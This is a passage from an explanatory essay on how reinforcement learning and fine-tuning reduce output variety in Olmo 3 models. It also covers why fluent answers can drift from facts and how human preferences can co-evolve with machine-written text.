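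Tests can check code, software can verify each step of a formal proof, and measured outcomes can check forecasts. These checks protect correctness better than variety. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning that rewarded code for passing tests kept 88% of the base model's variety, while rewards for following format instructions kept 99%. On grade-school mathematics, the Instruct version's reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety, as the model converged on one way to solve each problem.

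Narrowing is more dangerous when the most common answer is wrong. On questions that invite a popular misconception, the majority answer from 16 attempts was less accurate than a single attempt for every Olmo model, because the models kept repeating the misconception. *SynthSentry* (2026) points to a "fluency-versus-facts divergence" in language models trained repeatedly on model output. Readers who judge by fluency could miss this drift, so someone has to check the claims against records or measurements.

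Much writing can be checked only in part. A reviewer can check a translation for omissions and for errors in names and numbers, but can't verify that its tone is right. No test can establish whether a story is moving, whether a condolence letter sounds sincere, or how an answer should weigh the two sides of a political dispute. On questions about contested values, the Think version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of its variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

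Human judgment is the best evidence available where there is no outside check, but it can change too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* models a loop in which a system's output shapes what people like, and their choices then shape the system. If shoppers get used to machine-written product descriptions, the 36% in the illustration could rise, and human judges would no longer pull the model back towards human style. Developers could still measure how far a model's writing is from text written before 2023, but they could not judge from that which style is better.
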